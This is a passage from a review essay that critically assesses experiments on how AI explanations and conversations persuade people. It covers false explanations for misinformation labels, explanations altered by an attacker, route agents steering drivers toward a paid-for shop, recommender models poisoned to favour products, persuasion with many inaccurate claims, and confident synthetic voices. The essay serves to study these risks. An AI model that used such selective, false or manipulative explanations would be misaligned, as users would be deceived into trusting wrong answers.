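|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change with a false explanation | +0.32 ($p = 0.009$) | −0.72 ($p = 0.0001$) |

The wrong label alone caused most of the harm, and adding an explanation increased that harm by a little under half. Since both groups saw a label, the extra effect must come from the explanation or from chance. The $p$ values make chance look less likely than it is, because the analysis treats all 11,780 ratings as independent even though each person gave 20 of them. The result for true headlines would probably hold under a stricter analysis, but the result for false headlines might not.

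#### Were false explanations more persuasive than honest ones?

Danry and colleagues also report that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that false explanations, like false news, may be more novel and emotional. The paper's title comes from this finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the comparison with bare labels, partly because the researchers hadn't preregistered this analysis.

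The bigger problem is that they measured the size of each change, and people who start out roughly right have more room to move in the wrong direction. Suppose a reader rates a true headline 4. An honest explanation can raise her rating by at most 1 point, but a false one can lower it by up to 3. If each explanation moves her a third of the way to its end of the scale, the honest one changes her rating by 0.33 and the false one by a full point. The false explanation then looks three times as persuasive, although both moved her a third of the way.

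A more modest conclusion is that people found false explanations about as convincing as honest ones. The MIT Media Lab project page, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*, lists another publication whose title calls deceptive systems "just as convincing as honest" ones. Readers also had little in the style to warn them, since the researchers found no significant differences between the false and honest explanations in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

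#### Logic and knowledge as protection

Some of the false explanations were also logically invalid. Danry and colleagues use this term for an explanation that could be true without making the AI's label true, such as "This email is genuine, because the bank sends thousands of emails a day." People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid ($p = 0.02$). If about half the explanations were invalid, the valid ones added roughly 0.5 points to belief and the invalid ones 0.15.

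Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could protect them, but the result for true headlines doesn't fit that idea. Readers who notice that an argument against a true headline is invalid should keep believing the headline, yet invalid explanations were associated with slightly lower belief (−0.31, $p = 0.13$). The study also used only 28 headlines, so a few unusual ones could have produced the difference. Logic also wouldn't protect people from a valid argument based on invented facts.

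Self-reported knowledge gave little protection either. When the AI gave honest labels without explanations, people who said they knew more about a topic judged its headlines better, but this advantage disappeared when the labels were wrong. With false explanations, people who claimed more knowledge believed false headlines slightly more (0.18 points per standard deviation of claimed knowledge, $p = 0.02$). Danry and colleagues suspect that these people were overconfident. However, participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel well informed.

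Scores on a short test of reflective thinking made no detectable difference to how much the AI misled people. People who trusted AI more were more affected by wrong labels, but the additional effect of the explanations was not detectably larger for them than for sceptics.

### The trust gap

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, treat misleading explanations as a security problem. They imagine an attacker who can't change an AI system's answers but can change how it explains them, and who wants people to trust the wrong ones. To measure the attacker's success, they define a trust gap (their full term is "trust miscalibration gap") for each question $q$ and style of explanation $s$:

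$$\Delta T(q,s) = \mathbb{E}_u[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))] - \mathbb{E}_u[T(u,q,e_B(q))].$$

Here $T$ is user $u$'s trust rating from 1 to 7, $e_A$ is an explanation of a wrong answer, $e_B$ is an explanation of the right one, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over users. If users rate the wrong answer 4 on average and the right one 5.5, the gap is −1.5. A gap of zero is a bad result, because it means that users trust wrong answers as much as right ones. Users who could tell the two apart would produce a large negative gap, and a positive gap means that they trust wrong answers more.

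In the experiment, 205 people each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. The answer was wrong for 30 questions and right for 10. Participants rated their trust and then picked the main reason for their rating.

| Main reason given | Share of ratings (wrong / right answers) | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
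| The explanation | 65% / 65% | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Own knowledge | 20% / 25% | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Attitude to AI | 14% / 11% | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the top row, where trust in wrong and right answers was almost equal. They conclude that people who rely on explanations can't detect wrong answers. Across all ratings, however, people trusted right answers 0.37 points more than wrong ones.

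Grouping participants by the reason they gave makes the top row, "explanation", look worse than it is. Participants who knew the answer to a question would mostly have chosen "own knowledge", so the "explanation" row was left with people who had little other basis for judging. They would probably have struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, however good or bad the explanations were. The "explanation" option also covered both "convincing" and "not convincing" explanations, so the row includes people who distrusted an answer because they thought its explanation was poor.

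This experiment and the one by Danry and colleagues measured different things, so the row for people's own knowledge doesn't necessarily contradict their finding that knowledge didn't help. Knowing the answer protects people better than feeling familiar with the topic. Someone who remembers the answer to an exam question can reject a wrong one, but someone who follows politics closely may have no idea whether a particular headline is real. People who relied on their own knowledge still rated wrong answers 4.47 on average, above the middle of the scale, presumably because some of what they thought they knew was wrong.

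#### Persuaded, or unable to tell?

Fan and colleagues showed every answer with an explanation, so their experiment can't separate persuasion from failure to notice an error. Without an explanation, people who know nothing about a question might have rated the wrong answer 4.5, in which case the explanation added nothing, or, say, 3.5, in which case it added a point. The experiment would produce a rating of about 4.5 either way. Danry and colleagues' experiment, which included bare labels, makes it more likely that explanations add something, but the size of the effect could be quite different for exam questions.

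The meaning of the ratings is also unclear. One sample question asks what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing, and the AI wrongly answers that the epiglottis moves upward. Its explanation compares the epiglottis to a lid that covers the airway, which is correct except that the epiglottis folds down, not up. Participants then rate how much they trust the explanation, not the answer, so someone could reasonably give the lid comparison a 5 and still doubt the answer. Fan and colleagues interpret the rating as willingness to rely on the answer, but the experiment measured only trust, because participants never had to make a decision.

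The system was also wrong three times out of four. Participants' average trust fell only slightly over the 40 questions, from about 4.9 to 4.5, which suggests that few of them realised how inaccurate it was. People might trust a more accurate system more, and their trust would be better justified.

#### Which wrong answers people caught

People were much better at catching wrong answers to easy questions than to hard ones. On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones (4.73 against 4.53). This is what we would expect if people miss more errors when checking takes more effort, since an error is easiest to catch when a reader can work out the answer herself.

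The results also varied by subject:

| Subject | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Fan and colleagues say that misleading explanations work best in "fact-driven" subjects, where an authoritative tone seems natural, and worse in subjects that depend on reasoning or interpretation. History doesn't fit this theory well, since it is full of facts and people did better in it than in any other subject. A simpler explanation is that most people remember some history from school but know little about anatomy or accounting. The wrong options may also have been more tempting in some subjects, because examiners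 write them to attract students who half know the material.

Whatever the cause, the pattern is worrying for medical advice, since participants' trust was no guide to whether an answer about health was right.

### Neutral tone and citations

Fan and colleagues had Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, vary the tone and evidence in the explanations. The tone was neutral, flattering or empathetic, and the evidence was citations and statistics, equations (for mathematical questions only), or a general rationale with no outside source. In most subjects, people trusted a neutral tone more than flattery or empathy. They also trusted explanations with citations or statistics more than those without outside evidence. The two combinations with the largest trust gaps, +0.91 and +0.86, both had a neutral tone and citations.

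The ranking of combinations is weaker evidence than it looks. Fan and colleagues say that nearly all the most persuasive combinations were neutral, but their ranking shows six neutral combinations in the top ten and six in the bottom ten. The design allowed 126 combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, so each combination got an average of about 45 ratings of wrong answers and 15 of right ones. If the gap for a combination is based on so few ratings, it could easily be off by half a point or more, and the largest of 126 such gaps will usually be due largely to chance. The averages for each tone are based on many more ratings, and they agree with the experiment in which humour made arguments less convincing while the content stayed much the same.

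If readers trust neutral explanations most, neutral wording isn't necessarily safe. A provider might remove praise, jokes and emotional appeals, hoping readers will judge the reasons on their merits. That may help a reader who would otherwise have been flattered into agreement, but flattery is also a warning sign, which a false explanation written like a textbook lacks. Fan and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations persuade most when they "look like expert communication".

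A neutral tone could raise trust in right and wrong answers equally, so this doesn't mean that it makes readers worse at telling them apart. Fan and colleagues don't report the trust gap separately for each tone, so we can't tell from their results whether it does. Their results do suggest that readers can learn almost nothing from a neutral tone about whether an answer is correct.

Citations are harder to classify because they aren't only a matter of delivery. A citation implies that evidence exists and that the reader could look it up, and it can be false, or real but irrelevant. Looking it up was difficult in this experiment because the survey displayed a warning when participants left the page, and the researchers excluded nine people who left more than five times. Citations could therefore seem authoritative with little risk that anyone would check them. Fan and colleagues think that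 effects would be larger in real settings, but the effect of citations could be smaller there because readers can open a link. That depends on how many readers do so, and many people never checked in the search experiment with a warm chatbot.

An explanation in a neutral tone can still mislead in many ways through its content. Ajwani and colleagues asked models to argue for wrong answers, then used GPT-4 Turbo to classify the techniques in the explanations. Over 60% of the explanations for common-sense questions presented facts or evidence selectively. In a second task, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, over 90% reinterpreted the question. Because the models were following instructions, these figures don't measure how often they use such techniques unprompted.

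### Explanations that follow good practice

Most advice on explaining AI decisions comes from research on what people like in an explanation. They prefer a few selected reasons to a complete account, and a comparison with an alternative to a list of probabilities. They also expect an explanation to be like a conversation. *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could use this advice to mislead people.

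Fifty participants looked at maps showing several routes with their travel times, and chose one. An AI agent then recommended a route, usually a longer one, and participants chose again. The idea was that a shopkeeper might pay a navigation company to send drivers past the shop. Each agent had its own way of explaining its recommendation:

| Agent | How it explained the route | How often people switched |
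|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | A long, true but uninformative account of how routes are chosen | Over 43% |
| Contrastive | A comparison with worse routes only | Over 43% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the driver's taste | 18% |
| Statistical | General formulas for travel time | 15% |
| Tabular | No explicit explanation, just a table of routes ranked by speed | 10.7% |

These figures measure what people chose, unlike the trust ratings in Fan and colleagues' experiment, although the journey was imaginary. Flattery was again ineffective. Of the two successful agents, one relied on the volume of information it gave and the other on a biased comparison, and neither needed to state a false fact about the routes. If they count as manipulative, it is because of what they left out or buried, which matters for the dispute over whether manipulation requires deception.

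Contrastive explanations can improve people's own skill, but Masters and colleagues' contrastive agent used a comparison that suited the shopkeeper. This is particularly awkward for designers, because the advice to explain by contrast leaves them to decide what to compare the answer with.

The table comes closest to a recommendation without an explanation, and it persuaded people about a quarter as often as the two successful agents. This supports the view that explanations themselves help persuade people. The comparison is imperfect because the table also showed people at a glance that a faster route was available, so part of the difference may be due to better information rather than the missing explanation.

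In Masters and colleagues' main result, 88% of participants (44 of 50) changed their minds at least once. That figure depends heavily on how many chances they had to switch. Someone who switches 30% of the time has an 83% chance of switching at least once in five attempts. Participants also lost nothing by switching, since nobody had to drive the longer route, and some may have gone along with a recommendation out of curiosity.

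At the end, participants could choose one agent to install in their car. Forty per cent chose the exhaustive agent and 38% chose the contrastive one. These two had misled people most often. Only 4% chose the flatterer. A company that picked its explanations by customer preference would therefore have ended up with the most misleading ones.

### A recommender with a favourite product

Masters and colleagues' participants could see the other routes and their times, but online shoppers usually see only a few recommendations from thousands of products, and don't know whether the system describes some more persuasively than others. Chen, Ma and colleagues studied the effects of such uneven descriptions in *Exposing the Biased Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models in Explainable Recommender Systems*, a 2025 conference paper. They tampered with the training data of four language models so that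 each wrote unusually persuasive explanations for one kind of product, such as a shampoo or a doll, and ordinary ones for everything else.

An automated judge found the biased model's explanation of the favoured product more persuasive than an untampered model's in at least 94% of cases. For other products, neither model had a consistent advantage. The bias would therefore be hard to spot from a single explanation. Someone would have to compare explanations across many products to find it, which a shopper can't easily do but a regulator or the company could.

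Chen and colleagues also report that the biased explanations led 20% to 50% of simulated users with established preferences to give up the product they would have bought. GPT-3.5 simulated each user from a real shopper's Amazon purchase history, and chose between the product that the shopper had bought next and the favoured one. The only human participants were ten volunteers, who rated how persuasive some explanations were so that the researchers could see which language model agreed with them best. GPT-3.5 came first, but its agreement with the volunteers was modest. On a three-point scale, its average precision was 73% and its average recall was only 50%, so on average it correctly identified half of the explanations that the volunteers had placed at each rating level.

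The experiment is good evidence that a recommender can learn to favour a product in its explanations, but weak evidence about how many shoppers would change their minds. A language model that reads two product descriptions has no budget, habits or dislike of a particular smell, and may be more easily swayed by persuasive text than a person. The experiment could also underestimate the effect, because a model doesn't get tired or shop in a hurry.

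## Whether facts or manner change minds in conversation

Unlike someone reading a product description, a person talking to a chatbot can object and get an answer within seconds. If they then change their mind, they may have been persuaded by reasons they could inspect, which is roughly what El-Sayed and colleagues mean by rational persuasion, or by the chatbot's fluency, confidence and charm. Researchers have tried to separate these influences in several large experiments, and on the whole the results suggest that the reasons matter more. However, false reasons seem to persuade people about as much as true ones.

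### Taking the facts out

In 2024, three psychologists reported that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by unusually large amounts (0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments). Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why. In their first new experiment, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. A model condensed this into one statement, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against it, and rated it again. For different groups, the researchers changed one feature at a time:

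- They warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds.
- They presented the conversation as a debate.
- They told the AI to inform people, not persuade them.
- They roughly halved the length of its replies.
- They told it to persuade without evidence or arguments.

Only the last change substantially reduced the effect. In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single message that addressed the person's own reasons was also effective, so a back-and-forth conversation was not essential. The AI without facts still told people that their theory was false, but this was much less effective than telling them so with evidence. The machine heuristic might lead one to expect that the AI's judgement would persuade people even without evidence.

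The other changes could still have had some effect. Most groups had about 130 people, and the researchers had planned for enough people to detect a halving of the effect. If a fifth of a neutral-seeming AI's success came from its manner, this experiment would probably have missed it. The AI also had an easy case to make, because there is usually plenty of evidence against popular conspiracy theories.

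### More claims, less accuracy

Political opinions are a harder test because both sides usually have respectable arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the model followed one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to "Be as persuasive as you can". Two political campaigning methods did worse than that plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on an extended personal exchange. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point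 on average.

The researchers also counted checkable claims, meaning statements that someone could look up, whether true or not. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models whose final training was done by commercial developers.

The most persuasive settings tended to be the least accurate. With the information instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and a fact-checking model rated 62% of them accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which the fact-checking model rated 78% accurate. People therefore received roughly twice as many true claims with the information instruction, but more than four times as many false ones.

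Training could also make models more persuasive but less accurate. In one method, a second model picked whichever of at least 12 draft replies it predicted would be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had told them to lie. But another method, which trained models to imitate successful conversations, raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same.

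The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the models were persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Telling one model to make information up also did not make it more persuasive, but this is weaker evidence because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

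### Why the number of claims might matter

If people respond to reasons, an AI should lose its persuasive advantage when it can't give as many. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared an AI with 56 debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. Most later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Finally, the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long as a debater's, sent at about the same speed.

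| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points | Words per message | Checkable claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 8.3 | 54 | About 3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 59 | Between 4 and 5 |
| AI at human length and speed | About 9.7 | 55 | About 12 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 | 294 | About 37 |

(The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%.) The limited AI did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners also rated it much lower on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, while their ratings of how enjoyable and understanding it was fell by about half as much. In a separate experiment, an unlimited AI described what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, it increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

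These results fit the idea that information persuades, but the limits changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims. The table also shows that the coached debaters were as persuasive as the limited AI with less than half as many claims, so each claim must have been more persuasive, or the debaters must have persuaded people in some other way. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, values or listening also did as well as those who relied on facts.

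Even if an AI is more persuasive when it makes more factual claims, this doesn't necessarily show that people are responding to its reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways in which extra claims could work. Each claim could add a little weight, a longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, or people could take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case without considering its contents. In the elaboration likelihood model, the number of arguments is a surface cue of this last kind, so an AI that gives people facts could still be persuading them by its manner.

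The fact-checks don't show which of these is right. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. But careful listeners would probably do the same if they had no way to check the claims. They could reason properly and still give an invented statistic about hospital waiting times the weight a real one would deserve.

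The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions based on surface cues fade sooner, so how long a change of opinion lasts is a weak test of whether facts or manner caused it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's effect hadn't shrunk by a larger proportion than the humans', so there is no sign that it depended more on surface cues.

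### Conversations with a right answer

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues used questions that had right answers, unlike questions about policy. Quiz takers earned more money for being right, and human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they had to argue for. The AI persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

| | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
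|---|---|---|
| Followed Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Followed a paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Quiz taker's accuracy with Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Quiz taker's accuracy with a human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude was slightly better than humans at getting people to follow right answers and much better at getting them to follow wrong ones, so discrimination between the two was lower with Claude (43 points, against 50 with humans). Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for a wrong one. If people responded in the same way to another system, it would improve their accuracy as long as it was right more than about 55% of the time. GPT-4o was well above that level on the predictions Marusich and colleagues used.

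Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. At the first question, people followed it about 13 points more often than they followed humans, but the difference fell by about a point with each new question. Nearly all the decline came from wrong answers, which people followed 1.6 points less often with each question, or about 14 points less by the tenth. After quiz takers had stayed sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude less often. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference.

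That kind of learning requires people to know some of the answers already. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people can't easily tell who is right. In three of its four experiments, students answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, then discussed five of them with an AI advisor. In the first four discussions, some advisors always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students switched answers. Some students were told the right answer after each discussion, while others got no feedback.

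| Fifth question | Feedback | Switched to an advisor who had always been right | Switched to an advisor who had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student had been unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student had been unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student had been sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student had been sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an advisor who had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one who had always been right. The researchers deliberately made this difference hard to notice. They chose the first four questions so that each student had been confidently wrong about half of them, so students couldn't tell from a disagreement who was mistaken. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers didn't face this difficulty, which may be why they became more sceptical. Real users are probably somewhere between the two groups, since they know some things but mostly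 ask about what they don't know.

#### What the arguments added

In the third experiment, some students saw only a hint, such as "The correct answer is" followed by the advisor's choice. On the last question, where the advisor was always wrong, they switched answers 17% of the time, compared with 42% after a conversation.

The same experiment contains some of the best evidence that people do weigh reasons. Among students who had disagreed with the advisor on an earlier question and had no feedback, 81% switched after a conversation when the advisor argued for the right answer, compared with 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Bare hints produced no such gap (25% compared with 32%). The quality of the arguments apparently helped students tell right answers from wrong ones.

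But true positions had an advantage over false ones mainly among people who already had a firm view. Jones and colleagues pooled all four experiments and estimated that the advantage was about 17 percentage points among people who had been 90% confident, and about 1 point among people who had been 50% confident. A small part of the advantage may have arisen because the AI sometimes abandoned a false position when challenged. Someone with no opinion about whether a bullet fired horizontally lands at the same time as a dropped one has little to test an argument against.

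### Strong words and flattery

The evidence for manner is weaker, partly because none of these experiments randomly assigned tone. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", than human persuaders did. In an exploratory analysis, these words accounted for roughly a fifth of Claude's advantage. However, in a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 used such words more often than Claude and was less persuasive. In the contest with debaters, the AI used fewer of them than its human opponents and still won. It also used fewer hedges, but adjusting for all these differences didn't reduce its lead. Words of certainty may help a little in a quick quiz, where there is little time for anything else, but they can't explain why AI persuades people in longer conversations.

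The evidence on flattery is harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues tagged 3,563 conversations for persuasive tactics, and flattery was the one most closely associated with success. When the AI flattered the student in its first message, the odds that the student would end up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high. Yet flattery did poorly in the experiments by Masters and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues. Praise may seem more sincere in a conversation, where it can respond to something the person has just said. Flattery may also be a result of persuasion, since an AI has more to praise in someone who is already starting to agree. Jones and colleagues controlled for the student's opening message, including whether it expressed disagreement, but only randomly assigning flattery could rule out this explanation.

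### Arguing back

People can also weigh the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view. People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

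This seems to be because people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. They would have tried to win the argument if they had been talking to another person.

If people drop their objections because they believe an AI won't change its mind, they are responding to something other than its reasons, which challenges the idea that they weigh those reasons freely. Who is speaking can be a good reason to believe a claim, if that person is likely to know. But the belief that an AI won't change its mind has no bearing on when someone should exercise. The customer talking to the energy company's assistant might accept its case for the fixed tariff simply because she never said "but I'm moving house in March".

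On the other hand, people argue to avoid losing face as well as to test a claim, so someone who feels no need to defend herself may listen better. Tomaino's results fit both interpretations, because questions about exercise times have no right answer. Repeating the studies with factual questions, and having the AI argue for the wrong answer in half of them, would show whether arguing less harms people's judgement by leading them to accept more wrong answers, or improves it by leading them to accept only more right ones. How much of the effect arguing back explains is also uncertain, since the researchers controlled what people believed about their partner but not how much people argued. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, presenting the conversation as a debate didn't make people noticeably less likely to change their beliefs.

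The same effect might have contributed to the result with debaters. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was human, and they rated the AI as more human-like when it wrote short, slow messages. Those messages may have been less persuasive partly because the listeners thought they were talking to a person and resisted more.

### Many true facts and a balanced picture

Suppose that an AI makes no false claims and that its listeners consider every one of them. It can still mislead them by choosing which facts to mention. Imagine that 40 true facts bear on whether a city should ban cars from its centre, 20 on each side and all equally strong. Each fact in favour multiplies the odds that the ban is a good idea by 1.2, and each fact against divides them by 1.2. A listener who starts at 50% and hears $n$ facts, all in favour, will reach odds of

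$$1.2^n : 1.$$

Three facts take her to 63% and 20 facts take her to 97%, but all 40 would have left her at 50%. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the one-sided conversation, because each claim is true and fact-checkers assess claims one at a time. The accuracy figures in these experiments have the same limitation, since they measure how many claims were true, not what the AI left out.

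The example also shows why selective use of facts is a more serious problem when an AI can present so many. A human campaigner with time for three points can mislead people only a little by choosing them well. If the listener knew that the AI could always find 20 facts for whichever side it was on, she should stay at 50%, as the ideal customer would in the Bayesian persuasion model. In practice, people seem to respond to a long list more as if the facts hadn't been selected.

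An AI instructed to inform people can still be one-sided. In Costello and colleagues' version, the AI no longer tried to persuade, but it gave only the case against the conspiracy theory. This did little harm because the theory was false, so a fair summary of the evidence would also have been lopsided. On a question such as the car ban, it would be a serious fault. The method can also promote false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories.

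They also point out that much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading too, so the effect of AI persuasion on society depends on what it replaces. A one-sided conversation with 30 mostly true claims may leave a voter better informed than a slogan would, but she would learn more from a balanced conversation.

### From opinions to a system's own answers

In most of these experiments, the AI argued for a position that the researchers had chosen. Its reasons explained why someone might hold that position, not how the AI had arrived at it, so faithfulness doesn't apply to them. A bank's system that explains why it refused a loan is describing its own decision. It can't support that decision with dozens of facts that the applicant could look up, because the relevant facts are about the model, and she can't see inside it. Even if she confirms that it has her income right, she can't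 confirm that her income was the reason for the refusal.

In the opinion experiments, researchers usually told the AI to persuade, and sometimes explicitly allowed it to lie, whereas a company might only want its assistant to answer the question. The size of the effects may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of ordinary explanations. The experiments also can't measure whether people rely too much on AI or can tell right advice from wrong, because they include no wrong advice for people to reject.

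The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues are more relevant because their questions had right answers. To a listener, a chatbot's argument for an assigned answer sounds much like its argument for an answer it chose itself. The comparison with bare hints should therefore apply reasonably well to chatbots explaining their own answers, at least on factual questions. It suggests that users who ask "Why?" become more likely to accept the answer, even when it is wrong, and that the explanation helps them spot errors mainly if they already know the subject.

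The findings about how much an AI says also fit Steyvers and colleagues' result that longer explanations make readers more confident in an answer. The amount may matter less when the assistant speaks, because saying 300 words takes about two minutes, while an AI can put them on a screen all at once.

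## Experiments with spoken AI

A spoken assistant has time to give fewer facts than a text chatbot, but listeners can also judge it by its voice. Psychologists know fairly precisely which features of speech make a person sound certain, and software can now add those features to any sentence. Researchers know much less about whether people are more likely to follow an answer when they hear it than when they read it.

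### How a voice sounds certain

Most early studies recorded people speaking with more or less certainty and asked listeners to judge the recordings. Speakers tend to change their pitch, loudness and speed together, so these studies couldn't show which change the listeners were responding to. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, varied the three separately. They recorded nonsense words and used software to alter the pitch, loudness and speed at random from moment to moment. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs of recordings, each with the same word and speaker, and chose the recording in each pair that sounded more certain. In another session a week apart, they chose the one that sounded more dishonest. The researchers then compared the average of the chosen recordings with the average of the rejected ones.

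| Feature | Sounds certain | Sounds doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch contour | Falls | Rises |
| Loudness | Louder at the start | Softer at the start |
| Speed | Faster | Slower |
| Variation in pitch and speed | Steadier | More variable |
| Average pitch | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Voices that sounded honest had almost the same features as those that sounded certain, although the effect of speed on honesty narrowly missed statistical significance. For 61% of pairs, listeners chose the same recording as both the more certain and the more honest. Chance would produce 50% agreement, and even people who heard the same pair twice in the same task made the same choice only 66% to 70% of the time.

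Goupil and colleagues then applied the average patterns to recordings and played them to new listeners. Of 20 French speakers, 17 rated the "certain" and "honest" patterns as significantly more certain than the others, and none did the opposite. English and Spanish speakers with no exposure to French gave similar ratings. A confident tone of voice may therefore work across languages better than a written hedge, though the researchers want to test speakers of tonal languages, which use pitch to distinguish words.

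Listeners' suspicions strongly affected how they judged honesty. When the researchers told them that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing, 8 of 20 listeners thought the doubtful voices were lying, while 7 thought the confident ones were. A customer who suspects the energy company of wanting a sale might likewise distrust its assistant because it sounds confident.

People also knew little about which vocal features they were using. When asked how someone who is certain speaks, most said with a lower pitch, which had made no detectable difference in the first experiment. They agreed that someone who is certain speaks louder, but not on speed or on whether pitch rises or falls. This matters for Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which depends on whether a person could easily become aware of an influence. A listener who tries to allow for the effect of a confident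 voice may correct for the wrong feature.

### Synthetic voices

Goupil and colleagues think that a doubtful tone is a natural sign of mental effort. Pitch and volume normally drop over a sentence as the speaker's breath runs out, and effort disturbs that pattern. If they are right, tone carries some information about how sure a speaker is, because it is partly involuntary. A speech program makes no such effort, so it can state a guess in the same confident tone as a fact.

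One common way to build a speaking assistant is to run three programs in sequence, as Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues did for the experiment in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026). The first turned the user's speech into text, the second (GPT-4o) wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud, with a default instruction to "Speak in a cheerful positive tone". The third program received the words of the reply but no estimate of how likely they were to be right. Unless a developer adds such an estimate and links it to the tone, the tone of an assistant built this way will match the reliability of its replies only by accident.

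Goupil and colleagues cite earlier research in which speakers who were trying to sound neutral came across as certain to listeners, so a neutral voice doesn't solve the problem. The finding fits Rathi and colleagues' result for plain written answers.

A hesitant voice might be more useful if an assistant used it only for the doubtful part of its answer, because it might draw attention to that part. In another of Goupil and colleagues' experiments, 40 people memorised spoken nonsense words without knowing that the study was about tone. They remembered words better when the voice sounded doubtful or dishonest ($d'$ of 1.80, against 1.68 for certain or honest voices). Applying this result to assistants is speculative, because the effect was small and the words had no meaning. These experiments also measured impressions and memory, not whether anyone followed advice.

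In a 2025 study of text and voice agents, cited by Frantzi and colleagues, Voorveld and colleagues found that people saw an agent as more human-like and more personal, and liked the brand more, when the agent's intonation matched the structure of what it was saying. Liking a brand more is no reason to think its advice is right, yet a company could easily see such intonation as a simple improvement in quality, because a voice that stresses the right words is easier to follow.

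### Ten minutes of conversation

Frantzi and colleagues asked 616 British adults to rate how far feminism had gone, from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). A control group of 164 then recorded a short statement of their own views, while the other 452 discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and could interrupt it, as in a phone call. Afterwards, everyone answered the question again.

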